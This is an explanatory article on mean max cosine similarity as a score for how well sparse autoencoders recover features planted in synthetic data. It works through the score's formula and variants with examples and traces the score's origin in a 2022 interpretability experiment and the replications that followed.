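# Mean Max Cosine Similarity as a Score for Planted-Feature Recovery

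## What does it mean to recover a planted feature?

Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) measures how well a sparse autoencoder recovers directions planted in artificial data. Sparse autoencoders are small neural networks that researchers use to break the internal signals of a larger network into simpler parts. In these experiments, researchers build data from directions they have chosen, train an autoencoder on the data without supplying those directions, and check whether it has learned them. MMCS is a single number that reaches 1 when every planted direction has an exact match among the learned ones. It came into use for this in December 2022, though several later studies report other scores, such as the share of planted directions with a close enough match. The experiments belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's outputs by its internal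 workings.

### Activations, features and superposition

When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies small language models whose activations have 512 or 1,024 entries. A list of n numbers is a vector, which you can picture as an arrow with a length and a direction in n-dimensional space.

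Most entries of an activation vector do not stand for one recognisable property of the input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single unit of a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Directions are a more promising unit of analysis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a feature as a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", which the network represents by a direction in the space of activations. When the property is present, the activation moves along that direction, and it moves further if the property is stronger. When several properties are present, their contributions add.

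Feature directions can overlap, and the standard measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For example, (2, 0) and (3, 4) have a dot product of 2×3 + 0×4 = 6 and lengths of 2 and 5, so their cosine similarity is 6/10 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. Doubling either vector doesn't change the cosine similarity, because it depends only on direction. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For vectors of length one, it equals the dot product.

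A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more than n features must therefore let some of their directions overlap, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues call superposition. The plane offers a small example. Draw three arrows of length one at 120 degrees to each other:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Each pair of the three feature directions has cosine similarity −1/2. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this arrangement in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to show when overlap does harm. If only the first feature is present, with strength t, the activation is t·f₁, and its dot products with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The last two values are interference, a response along directions whose features are absent. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the interference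 and leaves the correct strengths, so nothing is lost even though three features are stored in two numbers. But if all three features are present with equal strength, their contributions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method of reading the activation can distinguish this case from one where no features are present.

Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs and few occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. It kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. The number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

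### From a recipe for data to a sparse autoencoder

Planted-feature experiments turn this picture into a recipe. The experimenter fixes G directions of length one, f₁ to f_G, and generates each data point as a weighted sum

x = Σᵢ cᵢ fᵢ,

in which most of the coefficients cᵢ are zero. The directions stay the same for the whole dataset, while the experimenter draws fresh coefficients for every point. In Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, G is 3,200 and the space has 100 dimensions. In the simpler of their two settings each feature is present with probability 0.00625, so an average data point mixes 20 of them. Other generators add structure. The benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and some of them can appear only when a more general "parent" feature is present,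 as "golden retriever" implies "dog". In every version the training data consist of the sums x alone. The experimenter keeps back the directions and the coefficients.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) receives x and has to rebuild it by way of a wide hidden layer in which few units are active at a time. The hidden units go by the name of latents. Shi and colleagues prefer that word to "features" because whether a unit corresponds to a feature is the very thing in question. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes the activity of every latent:

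z = ReLU(Ex + b),

where E is a matrix of learned weights and b a list of learned offsets. The second half, the decoder, gives each latent j a vector dⱼ and adds these vectors up in proportion to the activities:

x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ,

usually with one more constant offset. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average over the data:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the total activity multiplied by a constant λ that the experimenter sets. Doubling the length of dⱼ and halving zⱼ would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of the dictionary vectors at one, as is common practice. Some newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. A TopK autoencoder, for instance, keeps the k largest activities for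 each input and sets the others to zero.

The equation that generates the data and the decoder's equation both describe x as a sum of fixed directions with few nonzero weights. The weights and directions are cᵢ and fᵢ in the data, and zⱼ and dⱼ in the decoder, so researchers read the decoder vectors as estimates of the planted features. A latent's decoder vector, scaled to length one, is its learned direction. The set of all learned directions is the dictionary, and the number of them is its width. The encoder's weights are a less natural estimate because they are used to detect a feature amid interference from others, and the best detector for a feature need not point along it. Cunningham and colleagues avoided choosing between encoder and decoder weights by forcing them to be equal.

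Two equations can have the same form without having the same terms. A theorem in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that the true directions, in some order, achieve the lowest possible loss if the features are so sparse that a data point almost never contains more than one, no two of their directions have a positive cosine similarity, and the autoencoder is wide enough. When these conditions do not hold, the estimates can be wrong even in principle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. Suppose that f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular and always present with the same strength c. The data then contain only multiples of f₁ + f₂. Two correct latents would incur a penalty of 2λc, while one latent along the sum gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41λc. Training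 therefore favours the single latent, although its direction is 45 degrees away from both features.

### Why plant the features at all?

Sparse autoencoders are meant for analysing real networks, whose true features nobody knows. Researchers have not even agreed on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions, including "properties that humans can interpret" and "properties to which a sufficiently large network would devote a unit of its own", and did not firmly commit to any. Without a list of true features, there is nothing to compare the dictionary with. Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily measured quantity that would show whether their autoencoder was working, as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, and reported finding nothing satisfactory.

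Reconstruction error can be measured without knowing the true features, but a low error does not show that the dictionary has recovered them. In the example of the three arrows in the plane, suppose the dictionary consists of the opposite arrows, d₁ = −f₁, d₂ = −f₂ and d₃ = −f₃. Because f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 0, the first feature equals d₂ + d₃, and each of the others is likewise the sum of two learned directions. If the encoder's weights are twice the learned directions, an input with a single feature activates exactly the right pair of latents, and the autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly. Yet every true feature is 60 degrees from the nearest learned direction. The sparsity penalty is higher for this dictionary, because it needs two active latents where the correct one needs one, but only experiments can show whether that difference is enough to make training recover the true features in practice.

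A low reconstruction error often does not mean that an autoencoder has recovered the planted features. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) first trained a toy network that compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well, and Bal could read their directions off its weights. Bal then trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on the activations to find these 22 directions. A feature counted as recovered if some learned direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, which means lying within about 26 degrees of the feature's direction or its opposite. With 13 active latents per input, the reconstruction error was 0.00031 and the autoencoders recovered 11% of the features on average. With 4 active latents, the error was about 34 times higher, at 0.01064, but they recovered all 22 features. This is probably because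 13 adjustable coefficients can fit a vector of eight numbers in many ways, so a close fit is weak evidence that the learned directions are the planted ones.

Bal's worst autoencoders may simply have had too many active latents, since an average input contained fewer than two features. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their autoencoders 3,200 latents for 3,200 planted features and setting the target number of active latents to 20, the true average. In their more realistic setting, where some features are common and most are rare, four SAE designs all reached an explained variance of about 0.71, meaning that their outputs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the planted features, nearly all from among the most frequent, while the TopK design recovered 43%. Designs with nearly the same explained variance can therefore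 differ about fivefold in recovery, although 0.71 is too far from perfect to show what near-perfect reconstruction would imply. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, the design with the best recovery reconstructed poorly, and another improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlaps between features without learning the features themselves.

Planted data reveal such failures because the true features are known. A feature in these data is, by definition, a direction that the experimenter put in. However, the data satisfy the method's assumptions by construction, and a language model's activations may not. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement, because a design that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a language model.

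### The scoring problem

Comparing the learned directions with the true ones by cosine similarity requires knowing which pairs to compare. Latents have no inherent order. Swapping two of them, along with their encoder weights, offsets and decoder vectors, leaves the autoencoder's output exactly the same, so the latent that corresponds to the first planted feature may be in any position. The two sets may also differ in size. Korznikov and colleagues used equal numbers of latents and features, but Bal had 128 latents for 22 features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for their 16,384 features, arguing that dictionaries for language models are always narrower than the unknown number of true features.

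Suppose that an autoencoder trained on the three planar features, which lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, has four latents and that their learned directions lie at 118, 5, 60 and 241 degrees. All the possible comparisons fit in a table of cosine similarities:

| | Latent 1 (118°) | Latent 2 (5°) | Latent 3 (60°) | Latent 4 (241°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ (0°) | −0.47 | 0.996 | 0.50 | −0.48 |
| f₂ (120°) | 0.999 | −0.42 | 0.50 | −0.52 |
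| f₃ (240°) | −0.53 | −0.57 | −1.00 | 0.9998 |

The dictionary contains all three features almost exactly, but comparing the first feature with the first latent, the second with the second and so on would give −0.47, −0.42 and −1.00. A sensible score therefore requires searching the table for matches, and its value depends on how the search is done. Searching along the rows finds a near-perfect match for each true feature, but searching down the columns finds none for latent 3, which lies midway between f₁ and f₂. A score could also require each feature to be paired with a different latent, which would leave one of the four latents unpaired.

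Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the goal of dictionary learning is that for every true feature, the dictionary should contain some direction close to it. MMCS follows the same reading, taking the largest cosine similarity in each true feature's row and averaging over the rows.

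## How is mean max cosine similarity computed?

For planted features f₁ to f_G and learned directions d₁ to d_J, the formula for MMCS is

MMCS = (1/G) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ),

with i running over the true features and j over the latents. The part after the sum sign is the max cosine similarity (MCS) of feature i, which is its cosine similarity with the closest learned direction. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use the formula in exactly this form.

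### From two lists of vectors to one number

After every vector is scaled to length one, the dot products of the G true features with the J learned directions form a table of cosines with G rows and J columns. MMCS is the average of the largest entry in each row. For the planar dictionary with four latents, it is 0.998.

A less accurate dictionary makes a better exercise. Suppose that the true features are f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (−0.6, −0.8), and that training has produced four latents with decoder vectors (0, 3), (4, 3), (−8, 6) and (0, −0.5). These have lengths 3, 5, 10 and 0.5. Dividing each vector by its length gives the learned directions (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6), (−0.8, 0.6) and (0, −1), and the dot products fill the table:

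| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Largest in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| f₂ | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| f₃ | −0.80 | −0.96 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

MMCS is (0.80 + 1.00 + 0.80)/3 = 0.87. The dictionary contains f₂ exactly, while f₁ and f₃ are each 37 degrees from their best match. This error is larger than a cosine of 0.80 may suggest, because the multiple of latent 2's direction closest to f₁ captures only 0.80² = 64% of f₁'s squared length.

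Taking the maximum solves both problems in comparing the two lists. Reordering the latents shuffles the columns but doesn't change the largest entry in each row. Each row has a largest entry regardless of the number of columns, so the lists can also differ in length. Two true features can share a best match, unlike in a one-to-one matching score.

Scores from dictionaries of different widths are not directly comparable, because adding latents can raise MMCS but never lower it. For this reason, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina gave every autoencoder in their comparison as many latents as there were true vectors.

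Filling the table is the only step that takes much computation. Each entry takes n multiplications, where n is the dimension of the space, so the whole table takes G × J × n. The encoder needs the same number to process G inputs. On the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, MMCS would therefore take about as much computation as encoding 16,384 inputs, a small fraction of the 200 million samples they use for training.

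Memory can be a tighter limit. The largest dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* have 131,072 latents. A table comparing two dictionaries of that size would have 17 billion entries and fill 69 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. But a program can work through the table in blocks and keep only the largest value so far in each row. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use blocks this way to compute the dot products among their true features.

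### Signed or absolute cosine

The entry furthest from zero in f₃'s row is −0.96, for latent 2, but it isn't the maximum because it is negative. Some researchers take absolute values before finding the maximum, which raises f₃'s MCS from 0.80 to 0.96 and the average from 0.87 to 0.92. Taking absolute values never lowers the score, and it also raises the score of random directions.

The ReLU is a good reason to keep the sign, because it prevents a latent's activity from being negative. Latent 2 can therefore only move the output in the direction (0.8, 0.6), which is nearly opposite to f₃. If features occur only with positive coefficients, as they do in most planted data, latent 2 cannot reproduce f₃. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, also argue that the opposite of a feature's direction would often stand for a different or even contradictory concept. Absolute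 cosines suit methods that allow negative coefficients, because f and −f are then interchangeable.

The choice between signed and absolute cosine similarity can determine whether a dictionary gets a low score or a perfect one. For example, a dictionary made of the opposites of the three arrows in the plane has a signed MMCS of 0.50, the cosine of 60 degrees, but an absolute MMCS of 1.

Papers use both signed and absolute cosines. *Sparse Transformer* and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* use signed cosines, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark matches latents to features by absolute cosine. Chen and colleagues define the max cosine similarity with an absolute value when describing their simulations but without one in their appendix, where they give its range as −1 to 1. A reader who wants to reproduce a score may have to check the code.

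The sign of a cosine can also show what kind of mistake an autoencoder has made. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with an average of two present per input, and trained an autoencoder limited to an average of 1.8 active latents. The latents for four of the features each picked up a component of the fifth. This component was positive when the fifth feature tended to occur with the other four and negative when it tended to occur without them. The paper's full table of signed cosines distinguishes these two errors, which would look the same if the table showed absolute values.

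### Which vectors and which latents

Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, and MMCS can use either. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina computed both versions for the same autoencoder. Their true vectors were not planted but could be read from the weights of a small language model trained on children's stories. In each layer they studied a component with 8,192 units, of which at most 8 could be active at a time, so its output was always a sum of a few known vectors. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 latents on the outputs of one layer. Its MMCS was 0.465 with decoder vectors and 0.410 with encoder vectors.

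The difference between the encoder and decoder scores is modest, but it affects how large an improvement looks. The researchers also trained a transcoder, a similar network that predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of rebuilding the output from itself. Its output vectors scored 0.709, which is 53% higher than the autoencoder's decoder score and 73% higher than the autoencoder's encoder score. The decoder is the fairer comparison because its vectors, like the transcoder's output vectors, add up to the reconstructed output. Chen and colleagues don't have to choose between the two scores, because their autoencoders use the same weight vectors in the encoder and decoder.

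MMCS also depends on whether dead latents are included. A dead latent never activates, so it contributes nothing to the reconstruction, but it still has a decoder vector. In the basic design, that vector stops changing because it receives no training signal. If latent 4 in the worked example is dead, including it gives an MMCS of 0.87. Without it, the largest entry in f₃'s row is 0 and MMCS falls to 0.60. The lower figure better describes what the autoencoder can use, since f₃'s only good match never contributes to a reconstruction.

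The formulas in *Sparse Transformer* and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* take the maximum over all latents, including dead ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report the number of dead latents separately. In a large dictionary, a few dead latents with roughly random directions will seldom be the best match for a planted feature, so including them probably matters most when a large share of the dictionary is dead.

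The list of true vectors can have dead entries too. In the language model that Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina used, 3.5% of the units were active on fewer than one in a million inputs. An autoencoder has almost no chance of learning these units' vectors, but the formula gives them the same weight as any others. The same is true of planted features that never occur in the training set.

### Averaging over latents

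The same table also yields a second score if you search down the columns. For each latent, take its largest cosine similarity with any true feature, then average over the latents:

latent-averaged MMCS = (1/J) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ).

In the worked example, the largest entries in the four columns are 1.00, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.80. Their average, the latent-averaged score, is 0.80, compared with an MMCS of 0.87. The difference comes from latent 3, which has no effect on MMCS because it is not the best match for any feature, but has a quarter of the weight in the latent-averaged score. With absolute cosines, the latent-averaged score is higher than MMCS, at 0.94 compared with 0.92.

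MMCS is high when every true feature has a latent close to it, whereas the latent-averaged score is high when every latent is close to some true feature. MMCS is like a search engine's recall, the share of relevant pages it finds, and the latent-averaged score is like its precision, the share of its results that are relevant. A dictionary can do well on one and badly on the other. If the dictionary had only latent 1, whose direction is exactly f₂, the latent-averaged score would be a perfect 1, but MMCS would be (0 + 1 − 0.80)/3 = 0.07.

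The gap can also be large in realistic experiments. Suppose each of 4,096 latents exactly matched a different one of the 16,384 features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark. The latent-averaged score would be 1, but only a quarter of the features would have an MCS of 1. The rest would average about 0.15 or less, since 0.15 is the average absolute cosine similarity between a feature in the benchmark and its nearest neighbour. MMCS would therefore be at most about 0.36.

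Papers do not always specify which average they mean. Chen and colleagues use "max cosine similarity" for the largest cosine between one latent and all the true features. *Sparse Transformer* averages over the true vectors. *Group-SAE* (2024), which compares pairs of autoencoders trained on language models, states the direction explicitly. It finds the most similar latent in the new autoencoder for each latent in the baseline, then averages over the baseline's latents. Swapping the two autoencoders would generally give a different number.

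The term MMCS is also used for comparisons that involve no true features. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) notes that researchers who study language models commonly replace the true features with a larger learned dictionary, or compare each latent with its nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In the second case, a high value means that many latents have near-copies. A reported MMCS is therefore clear only if the paper says which list it averages over and which it searches.

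### Activity has no effect on the score

The formula uses only the two lists of directions, not the data, the coefficients cᵢ or the activities zⱼ. If an autoencoder's decoder vectors match the true features exactly but its encoder offsets are so low that no latent ever activates, its output is the same for every input. Its MMCS is still 1 unless the researcher excludes dead latents.

A subtler failure is a latent that has the right direction but responds to only some of the inputs that contain its feature. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare the activities of two latents with a measure that works equally well for a latent and a true feature. For activity z and coefficient c, it is

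E[cz] / √(E[c²] E[z²]),

where E stands for the average over the data. The measure is 1 if z is always proportional to c and 0 if the two are never positive together. Suppose that a latent points exactly along its feature and has the correct activity on inputs that account for half of the feature's total squared strength, but is silent on the rest. The measure is then √0.5 = 0.71. If the latent covers only a tenth, it is √0.1 = 0.32. The feature's MCS is 1 in both cases.

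Suvorikova and colleagues proved that, even when reconstruction is perfect, two latents can have identical decoder directions but never be active on the same input, or perpendicular directions but proportional activities on every input. The proof doesn't show how often training produces such cases, but it does show that a latent's activity can't be inferred from its direction alone.

MMCS is also insensitive to how strongly latents respond. The sparsity penalty makes activities systematically too low, which Chen and colleagues call activation shrinkage. Suppose an input contains one feature with strength c, and a latent with activity z points exactly along it. If the penalty has weight λ, the loss is (c − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = c − λ/2 as long as that is positive. With c = 1 and λ = 0.2, the best activity is 0.9, so the autoencoder underestimates the feature by 10%. The latent's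 cosine similarity with the feature is still 1, because its direction hasn't changed.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives two reasons for comparing decoder vectors instead of activities. It takes less computation, and the decoder vector captures the latent's effect on the reconstruction. The second reason is only partly right, because the vector gives the direction of that effect but not its size, which the activity determines.

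Another advantage of comparing decoder vectors is that the result does not depend on the choice of test data. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared trained autoencoders by their activities, the average difference between the same autoencoders was 2.6% larger on stories about families than on stories about animals.

With planted data, the experimenter knows which features are present in every input, so there is little need to infer activity from direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso test each latent as a detector for the feature it most resembles. They compute its precision, the share of inputs where the latent is active that contain the feature, and its recall, the share of inputs containing the feature where the latent is active.

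## How did it become the usual score for toy models?

The idea of comparing each planted direction with its nearest learned direction is much older than the sparse autoencoder. It comes from dictionary learning, a branch of signal processing that represents each signal as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a shared list, called a dictionary. Researchers in that field call the vectors atoms, and an atom plays the same role as a latent's decoder vector. They also planted a dictionary in artificial data to test whether an algorithm had found the right vectors.

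### A pass mark for each atom

In *K-SVD*, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) ran such a test on a new algorithm for learning dictionaries. K-SVD alternates between two steps. It first holds the atoms fixed and approximates each signal with a combination of a few of them. It then adjusts each atom and its coefficients in turn to reduce the error on the signals that use that atom. The "SVD" in the name stands for singular value decomposition, the matrix calculation used to make the adjustment.

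For the test, they generated 50 random atoms in 20 dimensions and 1,500 signals, each a combination of three atoms. They tried three levels of noise as well as clean signals, with 50 trials of each. After training, they took each true atom d in turn, found the closest learned atom d̃ and calculated

1 − |d·d̃|.

A result below 0.01 counted as a success, and the score for a trial was the number of successes out of 50. Because every atom has length one, a success requires an absolute cosine similarity above 0.99, which means the learned atom must lie within about 8 degrees of the true atom or its opposite. Aharon and colleagues presented the test as following earlier papers, so the practice is older than 2006.

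The published rule has one ambiguity. It picks the closest learned atom by ordinary distance, and for vectors of length one

‖d − d̃‖² = 2 − 2 d·d̃.

The closest atom is therefore the one with the largest signed cosine, and an exact opposite is the farthest away. But the success formula ignores the sign. They probably meant opposites to count, since coefficients in K-SVD can be negative. If so, the search must also use absolute cosines.

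MMCS uses the same search but averages the best matches instead of counting recovered directions. In the worked example with four latents, the best matches were 0.80, 1.00 and 0.80, or 0.80, 1.00 and 0.96 in absolute value. The K-SVD rule counts one of the three true directions as recovered. If more training raised the first match from 0.80 to 0.95, that count would stay at one, but MMCS would rise from 0.87 to 0.92.

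Taking a mean also avoids having to choose a cut-off. Researchers have chosen different ones, so their counts of recovered features are not comparable. Bal used a cut-off of 0.90 and describes this kind of rule as the conventional test of recovery. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov and colleagues, counts features above 0.80.

### The December 2022 experiment

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge introduced MMCS to interpretability research in December 2022 in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim research report from their work at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They wanted to know whether a very simple method, the basic sparse autoencoder with a penalty on total activity (the L1 penalty), could undo superposition. They half expected it to reconstruct the data well without finding the true features, and were slightly surprised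 when it succeeded. They placed the method in the tradition of sparse coding, the wider field that includes K-SVD, but cited no precedent for the score.

They planted 512 features in 256 dimensions, drawing each direction at random. Random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities typically about 1/√256, or 0.06, in absolute value. One reader asked why they hadn't trained a network to arrange the features, as Elhage and colleagues had done. The reply was that random placement spreads the directions about as well without training another large matrix.

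An average data point contained about 5 of the 512 features, each with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average feature was therefore present in about 1% of inputs, but the researchers made some features more common than others. They drew 512 numbers from a normal distribution with a random correlation structure, so that some tended to be high together, and converted each to a value between 0 and 1. They then shrank the values exponentially down the list, which made later features rarer, and rescaled them to add up to 5. Finally, they included each feature independently, using its value as the probability.

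The report describes the features as correlated, meaning that the presence of one makes another more likely. A reader pointed out, and the reply acknowledged, that the procedure correlates only the probabilities. Once these are set, each feature is drawn independently, so seeing one feature in an input gives no further information about whether another is there. This makes the data easier than the description suggests, because features that occur together can lead an autoencoder to merge them.

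The autoencoder had 512 latents, as many as there were true features, except in experiments that varied the width. Its decoder had vectors of length one and no constant offset. The researchers scored it with MMCS because MMCS works for any order and number of latents.

### How penalty and width affected recovery

The researchers first varied the weight of the penalty. MMCS was high for weights between about 0.03 and 0.3, which they called a "Goldilocks zone". With a weaker penalty, an autoencoder could reach a low reconstruction error but still recover the features poorly. With a stronger penalty, too few latents were active, and at the largest weights none were.

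They then fixed the penalty weight at 0.1 and varied the width. Dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as true features recovered the features almost completely, and MMCS declined only slowly as the width increased. This suggested that researchers studying real networks, where nobody knows the number of features, could choose a generous width instead of guessing the right one.

Adding latents to a finished dictionary can never lower its MMCS. The slow decline is consistent with this rule because each width here was trained separately, and a wider autoencoder may learn different directions.

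When the researchers varied both settings together, they found that wider dictionaries needed larger penalty weights. On a heat map with logarithmic axes, the boundary beyond which the penalty was too strong ran diagonally. They concluded that users of the method would have to tune the width and the penalty weight together, which takes many more training runs than tuning them one at a time.

One reader found the diagonal suspicious. Adding useless latents should not change the point at which the penalty becomes too strong, so was the loss being divided by the width somewhere? It was. The penalty used the average activity of the latents instead of the total, so for an autoencoder with J latents and penalty weight α it was

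(α/J) Σⱼ zⱼ.

If J doubles while α stays the same, the penalty on each unit of activity halves. To keep the penalty constant, α has to grow in proportion to J, which gives a straight diagonal line on logarithmic axes. The good range of 0.03 to 0.3 at 512 latents corresponds to 0.24 to 2.4 at 4,096 latents, eight times the width. At that width, a fixed weight of 0.1 penalizes an active latent only as much as a weight of 0.0125 would at 512 latents, which is below the good range. MMCS may therefore have declined for wide dictionaries because the penalty was too weak, as the researchers suspected, and not because of the extra width.

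### An answer key for other measures

The Conjecture project's researchers ultimately wanted to choose a width and a penalty for real networks, where they couldn't calculate MMCS against true features. So they looked for signs of success that don't require knowing the true features, and used MMCS on planted data to check whether those signs were reliable.

One candidate was the number of dead latents. On the planted data, latents almost never died when the dictionary had no more latents than there were true features. They died when the dictionary was too wide or the penalty too strong. The largest combination of width and penalty weight that produced no dead latents was within the region where MMCS was highest.

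Another candidate used the two parts of the loss. As the penalty weight increased, the reconstruction error stayed roughly level and then jumped. The penalty term also had a level stretch before it fell to zero. MMCS was high where the two level stretches overlapped. The researchers also proposed a third sign, the similarity between dictionaries of different widths.

They then trained autoencoders on activations from a small six-layer language model, and the signs looked different. For example, no latents died even in the largest dictionaries. The researchers could not tell whether they had found the model's features. They listed several possible causes of the difference, including noise in real activations, too little training and planted data that were too simple.

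The planted data were fairly easy. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues object that earlier tests typically had only about two features per dimension, and they use 32 in their own. When all features were equally common, an autoencoder with the BatchTopK design, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while one with the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them.

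The difference depends on both the number of features per dimension and how strong a feature is relative to the interference from other features in the same input. In the 2022 data, a feature that is present has an average strength of 0.5. The average squared strength is 1/3, so five other features in random directions produce interference of typical size √(5 × 1/3 ÷ 256), or about 0.08, which makes the feature about six times as strong as the interference. In the data of Korznikov and colleagues, 20 features with strengths of about 1 share 100 dimensions. The interference is just under 0.5, so a feature is about twice as strong as the interference.

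TopK's success shows that recovery is possible under these harder conditions. Korznikov and colleagues did not test the plain L1 design on these data, so how the 2022 autoencoder would have done remains unknown from their experiment. Still, their results show that a high MMCS on easy data is a poor guide to whether a design will work on harder data.

### The update and the replications

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had already named the low ratio of features to dimensions as a possible weakness, and they increased the ratio in follow-up work in January and February 2023. In *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides they shared that April, they planted 512 features in 64 dimensions, or 8 per dimension. Two random directions in that space typically overlap by about 0.125, twice as much as before. They also replaced the exponential decline in feature frequency with a power law, so that frequency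 fell by a constant factor each time a feature's position in the list doubled, rather than each time it moved down a fixed number of places. This made the rarest features less extremely rare.

The slides use MMCS as the measure of recovery without further argument. Sharkey and colleagues plotted it as a heat map across widths and penalty weights, where the key labels yellow as "Ground truth features recovered" and pink or purple as features not recovered. They marked the method based on the two parts of the loss as deprecated, but kept MMCS.

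The original code was proprietary, so anyone outside Conjecture who wanted to repeat the experiment had to write their own. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs did so. They published their replication on 2 June 2023 and put the code on GitHub for others to test and extend. They placed their heat maps next to the originals, including the one for MMCS with the true features. Pierre Peigné had supplied some of the code for generating the data. Cunningham and Riggs also credited separate replications to Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and to Adam Shai.

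The replication also divided the penalty by the width, so it reproduced the diagonal. Two weeks later, Cunningham and Riggs corrected this in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, which extended the work to a small language model. They had noticed that the diagonal followed a constant ratio of width to penalty weight. Once they stopped dividing by the width, a single weight worked for a wide range of dictionary sizes. In a comment on the Conjecture report, Sharkey later called the division "pretty silly" and said it had made good settings harder to find than necessary.

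The repeated experiments thus support the finding that simple autoencoders can recover planted features, but not the finding that width and penalty have to be tuned together. MMCS correctly showed which combinations of settings worked, but the researchers had defined one of the settings incorrectly.

### MMCS as a finishing line

By September 2023, the score was also used as a target for training. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly*, Peigné (2023) measured how long an autoencoder took to reach an MMCS of 0.95, 0.98 or 0.99. Training stopped at 0.99 or after a fixed number of steps (140 in the smaller experiments and 400 in the largest). The data had 128 dimensions and 256, 512 or 1,024 true features, and the dictionary always had equal numbers of latents and true features.

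Peigné wanted to save computation by choosing better starting values for the decoder vectors. The usual choice was orthogonal initialisation, which starts from random directions as close to perpendicular as possible. One alternative was to start from a sample of the data points. Each data point is a sum of a few true features, so it already resembles them somewhat, and the score starts much higher.

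In Peigné's experiments, which initialisation method was faster depended on the target score. The new method, which starts from data points, reached 0.95 sooner than orthogonal initialisation with 256 and 1,024 features, but not with 512. For targets above 0.95, such as 0.99, orthogonal initialisation was faster in all three experiments.

Peigné's explanation was that the last stretch depends on rare features, which may be missing from a sample of data points or obscured by more common features. To test this, Peigné made some of the starting vectors more likely to resemble rare features. One technique grouped the data into clusters, took a random point from each cluster and subtracted the cluster's centre. In the best case, it reached 0.99 about 10% sooner than orthogonal initialisation. But the benefit varied irregularly as the share of such vectors changed, and Peigné warned that the results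 were "a bit weird and not very conclusive".

The target of 0.99 is the same number as the K-SVD cut-off, but it is applied differently. Aharon and colleagues applied it to each atom separately, while Peigné applied it to the average, which can reach 0.99 even if some features fall short. If every feature were equally far from its best match, averages of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99 would correspond to angles of about 18, 11 and 8 degrees, so going from 0.98 to 0.99 would mean reducing the angle by almost a third.

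### Why researchers adopted it

The score probably spread partly because the code was public. After June 2023, researchers could download the generator, the autoencoder and the scoring function together, and using the same score was the easiest way to compare new results with the old heat maps.

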